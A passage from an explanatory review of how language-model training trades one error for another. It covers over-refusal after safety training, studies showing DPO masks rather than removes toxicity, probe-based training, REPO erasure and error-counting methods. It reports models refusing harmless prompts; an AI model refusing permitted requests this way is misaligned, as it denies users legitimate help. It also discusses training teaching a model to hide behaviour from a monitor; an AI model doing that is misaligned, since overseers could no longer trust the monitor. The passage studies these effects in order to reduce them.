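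Errors in reasoning are harder to sort, because different faults can lead to the same wrong answer. The wrong answer "Alice has 5 apples" may come from a missing last step or a subtraction error. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* and *Learning from Mistakes* both used another model to label the types of error in the wrong solutions used for training. For the trained models, they report accuracy scores, so it is unclear which of these errors the models still made.

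### Fewer unsafe answers, more needless refusals

Safety training gives the clearest measured example of one error replacing another. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts to refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measures both kinds of error in three base models fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The training was SFT on good answers, with no penalty on bad ones, so the results show that safety training can replace one error with another, but not that penalties cause this. Razin and colleagues saw the opposite change with DPO, where training on pairs of refusals made two models comply with more harmful requests.

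As training went on, the smallest model gave fewer unsafe answers, but it also became much less willing to answer harmless prompts that sounded harmful. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 5% of harmful prompts but refused 66% of the harmless prompts in the OR-Bench test collection. Partway through training, the smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary request, to describe how a hurricane forms, also reached about 10%, even though the overall quality of its responses hadn't changed.

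The researchers explain this with the same step-by-step analysis that Ren and Sutherland applied to DPO. When training makes a refusal more likely for one prompt x, the probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x)

where K measures how similarly the model's logits for the two prompts respond to a change in its parameters. If K is large, an update for one prompt has a similar effect on the other. In samples of 25 prompts of each type, K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and it stayed high throughout the training. The model was learning to refuse, but not to tell the two types apart.

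Their remedy is to separate the two types of prompt before safety training. This contrastive stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful. A loss on one of the model's middle layers moves the internal vectors of prompts of the same type closer together and those of different types apart, and it acts most strongly on pairs that are hard to separate. The later layers stay frozen. The usual safety training then follows unchanged.

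The table shows the results in per cent. Needless refusals are averaged over four test collections that were not used in the contrastive stage:

| Model | Unsafe answers, safety training alone | Unsafe answers, contrastive stage first | Needless refusals, safety training alone | Needless refusals, contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 19 | 22.5 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 6 | 28.0 | 12.0 |
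| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 9 | 18.3 | 8.5 |

The contrastive stage roughly halved needless refusals in all three models, with little change in safety for the two larger ones. The researchers also tried adding harmless prompts from the same collection to the safety training data. On the same four tests, this reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's needless refusals to 22.5% but did not change the average for the other two. So the improvement came mainly from how the contrastive stage used these prompts.

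The remedy also had drawbacks. A judge model rated the two larger models' answers better than those of the same models without the contrastive stage in only about 46% of comparisons. Llama-3-8B's scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning also fell by two to six points. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, a method that would miss unhelpful answers without those phrases.

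Whether safety training reduces the total number of errors depends on what people ask. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 10 harmful ones and 50 that only sound harmful. An untrained model that answers all of them makes 10 errors, all unsafe answers. At the 7-billion-parameter model's rates, safety training alone would leave an average of 0.5 unsafe answers but add 14 needless refusals, raising the total to 14.5. Adding the contrastive stage would reduce the total to 6.6. A developer might accept even the increase to 14.5, because an unsafe answer can do far more harm than a needless refusal.

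### What DPO does to toxic text

A model can also stop showing a fault but still be able to produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for this ability inside GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model that readily continues some prompts with insults and swear words.

"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms" used DPO to train GPT-2 on 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one was a version steered towards toxic language. The trained model was then tested on 1,199 prompts from a different collection, selected because they draw out extremely toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, so the training carried over to new prompts. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

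In one published example, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word before DPO and with "work" afterwards. The swear word was still the third most likely continuation after training.

To explain the change, Lee and colleagues studied the model's neurons. The model has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors, a key and a value. As the model processes text, it carries a hidden vector from layer to layer. The inner product of this vector and a neuron's key determines how active the neuron is, and the layer adds the neuron's value to the hidden vector in proportion to that activity. Adding some of these values makes the model more likely to produce swear words.

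Suppose the hidden vector is (0.5, 1) and the key of a swear-word neuron is (1, 0). Their inner product is 0.5, so the layer adds half of the neuron's value, ignoring a further function that real layers apply to the inner product. If DPO slightly changes the earlier layers so that the hidden vector becomes (0.05, 1), the neuron contributes a tenth as much as before, even though its key and value are the same.

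Lee and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2. Those neurons were less active because small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the hidden vector. The researchers conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

Small changes to the parameters wouldn't prove this on their own, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Stronger evidence is that multiplying the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten brought the behaviour back, returning the toxicity score to 0.458. In the example above, the same step would change the key to (10, 0) and restore the inner product to 0.5. However, such a large boost might also make the original model more toxic, so the result shows that these neurons still work but doesn't show that DPO acted mainly by making them less active.

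Later work disputes that part of the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took four untrained models and set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each to its average level after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this should have reproduced most of its effect:

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity with all four groups changed |
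|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 17% | 0.138 |

(The scores come from a different toxicity classifier, so the figures for GPT-2 don't match those of Lee and colleagues.)

Most of the effect came from small changes across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their values point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups at once (last column) lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models and nearly as much in the other two.

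The two studies disagree about which neurons matter, but both suggest that the model can still write toxic text after training. Yang and colleagues describe this ability as thinly masked and expect that small disturbances anywhere in the network could bring the toxic text back. Their experiments support the claim that the changes from training are widespread, but they did not test how easily such disturbances would restore the behaviour.

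Both studies also treat toxicity as one quantity. Yang and colleagues split it into several directions in GPT-2 and found that the same neuron could reduce toxicity in one direction and increase it in another. A model might therefore swear less but produce more of some other kind of abuse, and a single score could fail to show the change. Scores also depend on the classifier. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (Beniwal and Singh, 2026) used two classifiers to test ways of suppressing toxicity without retraining, and concluded that using only one consistently underestimates toxicity.

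### Removing the ability as well as the behaviour

A penalty based on a monitor's verdict can teach a model to hide a behaviour from the monitor without giving it up. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) looked for this in DPO by using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to decide which outputs were toxic. Training against the probes substantially reduced toxicity, yet new probes could still detect it. With a single probe as the training signal, a newly trained probe reached an AUC of 0.926, and with ten it reached 0.992. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

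The model had therefore not learned to evade the probes, and it still represented toxic and harmless text differently. That difference doesn't mean it would write toxic text, since a model needs the same distinction to recognise an insult.

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method meant to remove the distinction between harmless and toxic text from a model's hidden vectors. Like DPO, REPO uses pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, but it doesn't directly penalise the probability of the toxic one. A small classifier is trained to tell from each token's hidden vector whether the token came from a harmless or toxic continuation, and the language model is trained to make that impossible. A second loss term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to those of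 the original model.

If the hidden vectors for a toxic continuation match those for a harmless one, the model makes the same predictions after both, so it can't continue in a toxic style. On toxic examples from the same dataset as the training pairs, GPT-2 small had a toxicity score of 0.096 after REPO, 0.139 after NPO and 0.151 after DPO.

The researchers then tried to bring the toxic behaviour back, in one test by fine-tuning each model again on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. They report that REPO withstood this and other attacks better than methods that only lower the probability of toxic text. This is a more demanding test than counting errors straight after training, because it also measures how easily the errors return.

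To reduce over-refusal, the contrastive stage makes a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts easier to tell apart. REPO makes the vectors for toxic and harmless continuations harder to tell apart, so a model trained with it might become worse at tasks such as moderating comments, and toxicity scores and perplexity would not reveal that.

It is also unclear how well one method will work for different kinds of failure. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) tried to remove toxicity with an approach similar to one used to remove dangerous knowledge, and got poor results. The paper attributes this to toxicity being spread across many layers, and adopts an objective that covers several of them.

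### Counting what replaces the error

The following invented example shows how a penalty can succeed against its target and still achieve little overall. A model answers 100 word problems before and after training that penalises one error, leaving out the last step:

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the last step | 30 | 5 |
| Makes another error | 10 | 30 |
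| Total errors | 40 | 35 |
| Correct | 60 | 65 |

The penalised error fell by 83%, but other errors tripled, so total errors fell by only 12.5%. A paper that counted only the penalised error would report a large improvement, and one that measured only accuracy would report a gain of five points, but both would miss the increase in other errors.

Even these totals leave out what happened to each problem. They would fit the following (also invented) results:

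| Before training | Leaves out the last step afterwards | Makes another error afterwards | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the last step (30) | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Makes another error (10) | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Correct (60) | 1 | 5 | 54 |

The model stopped making the penalised error on 26 problems, but it solved only 8 of them and made a different error on the other 18. It also got 6 problems wrong that it had solved before. The totals would be the same if 20 of the 30 penalised errors had become other errors, 5 had become correct answers and nothing else had changed. A developer would want to know which happened, because the model loses correct answers only in the first case.

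Most papers don't report whether the model stops making a failure or makes a different one. The report on Sequent-Prover gives part of the answer by counting the problems that only one of the two versions solved, but it doesn't sort the failures by kind.

Some answers would change even without training, because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem once and fail the next time. Researchers should therefore also run the untrained model twice and count how many answers change. They would need the same table for a model trained only on the chosen answers to find out whether penalizing the rejected ones caused the model to replace one error with another. They would also need problems that test for related errors that never appeared among the rejected answers, such as leaving out a middle step, to find out how far the training generalizes.

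A test can also be large enough to detect the fall in the penalised error but too small to detect a change in the total number of errors. In the example, the penalised error disappeared from 26 problems and appeared on 1 new one. The difference of 25 has a standard error of about 5, so the improvement is clear. For accuracy, the model solved 11 problems it had previously failed and failed 6 it had previously solved. The difference of 5 has a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be chance. With the same proportions, the test would need about 270 problems for the gain in accuracy to reach twice its standard error.
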